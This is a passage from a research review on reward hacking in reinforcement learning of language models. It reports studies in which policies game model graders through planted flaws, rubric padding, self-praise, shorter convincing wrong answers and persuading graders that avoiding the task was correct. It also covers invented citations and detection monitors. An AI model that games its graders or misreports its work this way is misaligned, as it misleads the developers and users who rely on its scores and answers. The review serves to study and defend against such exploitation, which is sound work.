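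The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 of 174,760 samples), so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the 14 patterns. Each pattern's share was 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% and varied between runs, so the same flaw in the same grader could be rare in one run and common in another.

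Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns, and the policy exploited the grader in 12 of these. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the grader accepted most often in only 6 of the runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the grader within 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which pattern a policy exploits first once it tends to produce several, but it gives little evidence of how often policies develop such tendencies on their own.

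Replacing a quarter of the examples is a large change. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the grader accepted the other more often. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the agent would exploit first.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One grader had an accuracy of 0.979, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had an accuracy of 0.933, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate grader accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. A small model built to check answers accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy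 exploited it.

Blocking a known flaw may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts before training. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited the grader in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones.

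The advantage formula explains much of this. If the grader accepts a share q of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets:

advantage = (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

In a group of eight answers, a worthless answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one the grader accepts, but +0.58 if the grader also accepts five right answers. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

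Rejections also affect whether an exploit spreads, because a rejected exploit gets a negative advantage. As a rough rule, a pattern spreads only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If a grader accepts a pattern half the time, training favours it on hard problems, where the policy's usual acceptance rate is 21%, and suppresses it on easy problems, where the usual rate is 64%. In one run, the pattern with the highest exposure was accepted 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for the policy's answers overall, and it never spread.

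The hard and easy problems also came from partly different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar link in agents that use tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across models. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions. Those shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, didn't depend on fooling a model grader.

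### Self-play against a grader without a reference

A reference answer at least gives the grader something to compare a plausible wrong answer with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied training without one. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each school-level mathematics problem and graded them itself. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

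After two rounds of this self-play, the share of answers that passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answer instead, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the pass rate did not inflate. The new wrong answers were shorter than the old ones and neatly set out, with arithmetic mistakes but no obvious tricks.

Other graders also found these answers more convincing, although the policy had never trained against them:

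| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own grader) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using the three-model panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three models accepted from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of problems. Agents don't always learn to exploit the grader. When Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and grader, the pass rate rose well above accuracy in three of five runs but not in the other two.

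The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. With a and b again standing for the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, and p for accuracy:

pass rate − accuracy = a × (1 − p) − b × p

The gap between the grader's score and the policy's accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning, so the gap could be as large as 0.80, and self-play produced a gap of 0.74. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 0.09.

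The grader still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to work out the answer for itself and to reject the policy's answer if unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted only 1.2%, although the policy's answer was visible in both cases. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which the visible answer influences the grader's supposedly independent calculation. A grader that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers.

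Zhou also trained a policy against a grader that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

### From mathematics to factual questions

Answer-first grading works only if the grader can answer the question. On programming problems, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter grader less reliable, because most of that grader's solutions were wrong. A grader for a search agent would often need to do its own research, which could take as much compute as a rollout. One researched answer could be used to grade every rollout of a question, but it would then be a new reference answer. If the dataset already has a good reference answer, the grader doesn't need to solve the question, and the BrowseComp prompt tells it not to try. The method also needs answers short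 enough to match exactly, so it doesn't help with long reports.

Zhou tested one set of factual questions, TruthfulQA, and found no exploitation. But the policy already answered 89% of them correctly, which left little to exploit. Search agents, by contrast, usually train on questions they often get wrong.

In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o graded the factual answers using SimpleQA's prompt and reference answers. They warn that a weaker grader may accept wrong answers that are excessively long, and that this can lead to reward hacking. They give no measurements of this, and their model answers from memory, but the warning is plausible because a grader can more easily miss a contradiction of the reference in a long answer than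 in a short one.

The formulas for exposure and advantage apply to any GRPO run with right-or-wrong verdicts, including those that train search agents. Low success rates on many search questions make exploitation more likely, because a single accepted wrong answer can receive all of the positive advantage in its group. Search agents may not be able to exploit the same grader flaws, though. An answer with no content is easy to reject when the reference is a person's name, so a search agent is more likely to be rewarded for overlong answers or lists of candidates.

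The rule about acceptance rates suggests that if an agent earns a reward on 20% of its attempts, training will favour overlong answers only if the grader accepts more than about 20% of them. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, a grader given a right-or-wrong prompt accepted 3% of wrong short answers. That average is well below 20%, but the rate could still exceed 20% for a style the grader is especially prone to accept. On questions the agent almost never gets right, a much lower acceptance rate would be enough.

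### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

A policy can learn to exploit a grader's flaw without a planted pattern if the flaw rewards something the policy already does often. Most language models readily write headings and bulleted summaries, and many rubrics include general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that learns one tidy template can earn credit for such a criterion on every question, whatever the template contains.

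In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this without planting any mistakes in the grader. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

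The decline was steeper on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, where Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Claude can also grade wrongly, but a constant bias in either grader couldn't make Claude's score fall while the other grader's rises. Some of the ResearchQA decline may simply be due to truncation, since every late answer ran up to the length limit and some probably stopped before reaching useful material.

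Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All rollouts of a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward for it only on steps that include that criterion. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

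| Criteria left out | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the policy trained with the full rubric scored 10 points higher at its peak than the policies trained with dropout did late in training. Stopping training at that peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, but a developer can find the peak only with a second, better grader. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, though it has to grade only occasional tests.

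Rubrics often include the same requirement twice, which weakens dropout. If each of two matching criteria has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and leaves them out together. It raised Claude's scores further at every model size.

By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, from 28.2 with the unmodified rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu may face the same risk because it keeps the added criteria on which its reports differ most, although it also adds new criteria to penalize faults as they appear.

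### Biases planted in a rubric grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows which flaw the policy will exploit or exactly when it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in order to find out. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

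The four biases favoured particular words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a certain layout. Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the favoured feature was in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

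| Training data | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both sets, the policy took longer to exploit a feature that was less common in good answers. This makes sense because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. In a research report, headings and confident summaries probably accompany good content more often than self-praise does, so a policy might exploit a grader's bias toward them early.

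The policy that learned to praise itself on HealthBench scored 36.1 on that benchmark, down from 42.8 before training, while a policy trained without the bias scored 47.4. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a model grader, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for its unbiased counterpart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the test grader shares some of the planted preferences, in which case a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have missed the damage.

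Someone who doesn't know a grader's bias can still detect its exploitation from training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began. The best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

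*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that scored certain words highly, although nobody had deliberately introduced that bias. A program rewrote a model's prompt to raise the grader's score for how well the model explained the defects it found. The new prompt led the model to open every explanation with technical terms that the grader scored highly. The score rose, but the model's precision in finding defects didn't change. The program changed only the prompt, so even a process without reinforcement learning can exploit a grader.

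### Repairing a rubric before training

A policy can also exploit gaps in the rubric itself, like the one that let the invented statistic through in the earlier drug report. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that searches for such gaps before training begins. A language model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If the answer gets full marks and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and serious, another model revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

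Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 73.97% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.69%, so most of the gain depended on having a bad answer to work from. The repairs made the rubrics only slightly longer.

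They then trained three policies on 2,000 ordinary user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some of its leads were small. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, it beat the best competing method by 1.5 points with the weakest policy and by 0.3 with the strongest. These results are only indirect evidence about exploitation, because the study doesn't report whether the training score and an independent score diverged during training. For research reports, the model that confirms a defect would also have to recognise invented figures, which it often couldn't do without the source.

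### Graders that reason before scoring

A grader that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests without reference answers. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before scoring. They then used both kinds as the reward for training three policies with GRPO.

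Graders with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but they had very different effects in training. Policies trained against graders without reasoning got ever higher scores from those graders, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them began to fall. Giving these graders rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't solve the problem. Policies trained against reasoning graders got high scores from both their graders and gpt-oss-120b, which looked like a success.

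When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the grader that this was the right response, even though the grading prompt included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test and ranked above o4-mini, a much stronger model.

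This weakens the usual check for exploitation, which is to have a different model grade the results. A fall in the second grader's score, as in the medical runs with Claude, is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the answers have improved. People need to read a sample of them. Search agents with short reference answers are less exposed to this exploit, because the grader can detect that the right name is missing. The risk is greater for long reports without a reference, and for rewards that depend on a grader's judgment of whether the agent was right to abstain.

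## Whether hallucination falls or moves elsewhere

An agent can reduce one kind of error by making more of another. It can give fewer wrong answers by refusing more questions, which is largely how AWA-RL's agent reduced its wrong answers. It can meet more of a rubric's criteria by writing a longer report, which can contain more false statements. It can also replace invented sources with real pages that don't support its claims.

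Suppose training turns a report with 10 claims, 2 of them false, into one with 40 claims, 6 of them false. The share of false claims falls from 20% to 15%, but the reader now gets six false statements instead of two. To find out whether hallucination has really fallen, researchers need to count several things before and after training:

| Measure | If hallucination falls | If it moves elsewhere |
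|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | Fewer | Fewer |
| Refusals of answerable questions | No more than before | More |
| False claims per report | Fewer | As many or more |
| Citations that don't exist or don't support the claim | Fewer | As many or more |

Many comparisons of search agents report only the accuracy of final answers, which can improve in both cases.

### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

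In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, studied how rubric rewards affect long answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. They calculated the reward with the same formula as Gunjal and colleagues' weighted checklist. The model answered from memory, without a search engine.

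The graders were chosen from several models that checked rubric criteria on 2,000 answers from the untrained policy. Their verdicts were compared with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Grader | Agreed, medicine | Agreed, science | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
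|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error figures are shares of all checks, which makes them look smaller than the false positive rates in earlier sections. The untrained policy met only about 25% to 30% of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini therefore marked about one in seven unmet criteria as met in medicine, and more than one in four in science.

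Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. The four main runs, one for each grader in each subject, were otherwise set up identically. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted since the previous check. They counted a new credit as incorrect only if all three panel models rejected it:

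exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

Under the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical task with the weak grader showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

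The rates are probably too low, because one favourable panel vote was enough to clear a credit. However, some of the rise may not be due to worse exploitation. A weak grader makes random mistakes throughout training, and those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once the policy stops improving.

HealthBench scores are separate evidence that training with the weak grader went wrong. The policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316 and had no similar decline.

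The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 incorrect credits, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required a drug's main side effect and how often it occurs, a grader might accept an answer that left out the frequency. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related.

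Running three frontier models as a panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

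The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

This test also showed how much a rubric score depends on knowing what to include in an answer. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak grader never scored above 0.38.

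### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

Checking the criteria accurately did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with those from the policy trained with the strong grader. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the changes in a second test on HealthBench questions.

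| Quality | Original model | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The policy's answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters before training to 5,778 after. The panel's instructions tied the factual score to the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer would therefore lose points even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

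A separate count of claims suggests that this is roughly what happened. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those with higher rubric scores tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.42) and more false claims (0.18), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.03). More false claims are still a problem for someone who has to rely on the whole answer.

To explain the result, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they ask the grader to check:

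| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning topics, facts or items on a list | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Including a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Being free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Criteria that reward including something make up 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them that the policy met rose by 14.9 points after training. That accounts for about 13.4 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total score. Criteria about errors and unwanted content make up only 8.6% of the weight, and the policy met slightly fewer of them after training. The researchers think this happened because rubric writers can easily list what an answer should mention, but not every way it might be false or misleading.

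This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by changing the weights and retraining. The smaller decline on HealthBench doesn't test it either, because although HealthBench gives more weight to faults (22.5%), the policy was trained on the other rubrics.

Using the strong grader instead of the weak one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original when the graders had no rubric.

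All of these quality ratings come from models. Medical and science experts checked some verdicts on individual criteria, and the panel models agreed with the experts fairly well, but this doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences. The instructions for rating without a rubric told the panel to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Each setup ran only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures. A search agent might make fewer mistakes when it adds facts, because it can look them up.

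*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested whether rubrics detect false claims in reports by a research agent. It replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. Rubrics written from the question alone failed to give the original report the higher score in 13.2% of pairs, compared with 6.1% for rubrics that drew on collected evidence.

These failure rates are low partly because each altered report had several errors to find. If every report had four errors, and the rubric had an equal and independent chance of catching each one, it would catch a single error about 40% of the time without the evidence and 50% with it. An agent could therefore occasionally add a false statement without losing reward.

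### Fake citations before and after post-training

A grader that rewards citations without checking them could also encourage an agent to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in released models and registered the predictions before collecting answers. The study followed three families of open models, based on Llama and OLMo, through four stages. Each family started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers trained it to imitate example answers, tuned it on preferences between answers, and produced a final version.

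All twelve models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four prompts, without a search engine. A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for works that don't exist. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web access reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake.

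On questions about obscure real works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. After Naboulsi added three more models, the figures were 8.1% and 44.8%. Part of the rise comes from how often the models cite, since a model that rarely cites has few chances to invent a source. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version.

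The prompt also had a large effect. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers across all questions for the original twelve models.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question and a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking post-trained models for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. With the additional models included, the rate for post-trained models rose by nearly the same amount, from 35.2% to 74.9%. The fall for base models almost disappeared, because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated more when asked for citations.

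Fabrication rose with post-training about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, and with fifteen models it rose slightly more steeply for the well-known works. This contradicts Naboulsi's prediction that it would rise most for obscure real works. The reasoning was that if training rewards answers that look well sourced, a model should be especially likely to invent a citation when a real one exists but is hard to remember.

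The timing of the increase also makes reward a doubtful explanation. Most of it was present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning. At that stage, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times those of the base models. They rose to 17 times after preference tuning and stayed there in the final versions. Learning to follow instructions could therefore explain much of the result, since a model that tries to provide the requested citations will sometimes invent them.

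Naboulsi tested whether a grader that doesn't check sources could reward fabrication by training a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the journal names looked, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that counts sources could therefore encourage fabrication, but the study doesn't show that any developer's grader did. Proving that would require training models with different rewards.

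The exact fabrication rates are uncertain. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the checking system was right about 72% of the time after weighting. It often labeled real citations as fake, and became more likely to do so partway through the study. Naboulsi found no sign that this change affected some training stages more than others, so the comparison between stages is more reliable than the rates.

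### From invented sources to misused ones

Developers can largely prevent a search agent from inventing references by limiting what it may cite. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent to find the paper that a passage should cite, and the agent must choose from the papers it has retrieved. The chosen paper therefore exists, but it may still be the wrong one.

Learning to match citations with evidence seems to take longer than learning to format them. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained agents to write peer reviews and replies to them, with separate rewards for format and for avoiding hallucination. The format reward levelled off within 100 steps, while the hallucination reward improved slowly until about step 800. The hallucination result is a training reward, so it doesn't measure how many false claims the reviews contained.

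Comparisons of finished agents suggest that misused evidence is harder to remove than invented evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight systems that carry out research projects and report on them. The strongest systems invented sources or results much less often than the others, but all eight made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate. A typical report claimed that an experiment had tested a hypothesis when it hadn't.

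In papers written by AI research agents, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found 53 numbers without proper support, and 47 of them were real values taken from the wrong place in the agent's files. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or gave an older method's result as the new method's. A checker that only checks whether a number appears in the files would accept these errors.

Web citations have a similar weakness. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites research by Onweller and colleagues in which deep research agents mostly gave working links to relevant pages, but were much less accurate about what the pages said. Accuracy fell further as the agents made more tool calls. These studies show why a reward for citing real, relevant pages isn't enough, and why VERITAS and C-GRPO check what the agent does with the retrieved text. None of the studies compares the same agent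 before and after training with a model grader, so they can't establish that such training causes the misuse.

### Training that reduced false claims

A model grader can reduce false claims when the reward depends on whether it finds any. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a grader that compared each answer with web documents collected in advance. The reward was 1 if the grader found nothing in the answer that contradicted the documents, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with two others. The general chat score comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a model grader.

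| Training reward | False share of claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | General chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Score for supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions anywhere | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on a general quality rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Rewarding supported claims reduced false ones, but the answers became vaguer and the chat score fell by more than 12 points.

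With the no-contradiction reward, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore dropped from about 21 per biography to 5. Different models checked the claims in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to satisfy one grader.

On short questions, many wrong answers turned into refusals. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the model refused 55.2% of the questions after training. The published figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. This is an improvement for a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

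An "I don't know" earned the full reward of 1, so the reward alone gave the policy no reason to answer. The penalty for drifting from the original model kept the policy from refusing every question. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that avoided contradictions. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the good results depend on the penalty and this stopping rule as well as the reward.

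The grader looked only for contradictions, so an invented detail earned full reward if the documents didn't mention the subject. The tests on long answers required evidence for each claim and still showed large improvements, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited this gap much. The policy had no search engine, so these results don't show whether the reward would help an agent that can look up missing facts.

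Agents that consult documents face a similar trade-off between saying more and making fewer mistakes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compared rewards for customer-support agents that use a company's knowledge base. One reward measured only whether the agent's claims were supported, while another also measured whether the agent covered the points in a human operator's reply. With the second reward, the agent answered more often and matched the customer's request better, but it also hallucinated more.

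### An attempt to repeat the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce published improvements in factual accuracy from five training methods, which did not include the no-contradiction reward. None of the results reproduced in full. They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the models on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for long answers. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly improved on the original model.

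The failures were partly measurement problems. The KnowRL method appeared to raise accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.00% to 5.71%, but its model refused most of the questions and the score excluded refusals. The FAITH method was designed for short questions, and its model's long answers shrank to a single word.

A third method, FactGRPO, rewarded the share of an answer's claims that had support, with a small adjustment:

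reward for accuracy = supported claims / (1 + all claims)

An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 earns 4/6, or 0.67. An answer with 40 out of 50 earns 40/51, or 0.78, although the share of supported claims is the same. The policy can therefore increase its reward by adding true statements, whether or not they answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) had warned that irrelevant answers could inflate this kind of reward. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies.

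The test of FactGRPO used only a tenth of the published training, so it isn't strong evidence against that method. But removing irrelevant claims lowered the measured share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. Changing the grader or the source of evidence also shifted the results more than any training method did.

People can't easily settle these disagreements by checking the claims themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested PhD-level specialists on claims whose correct labels were known. Without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Errors on that scale could hide a modest change in the number of false claims or make it look as if one had occurred.
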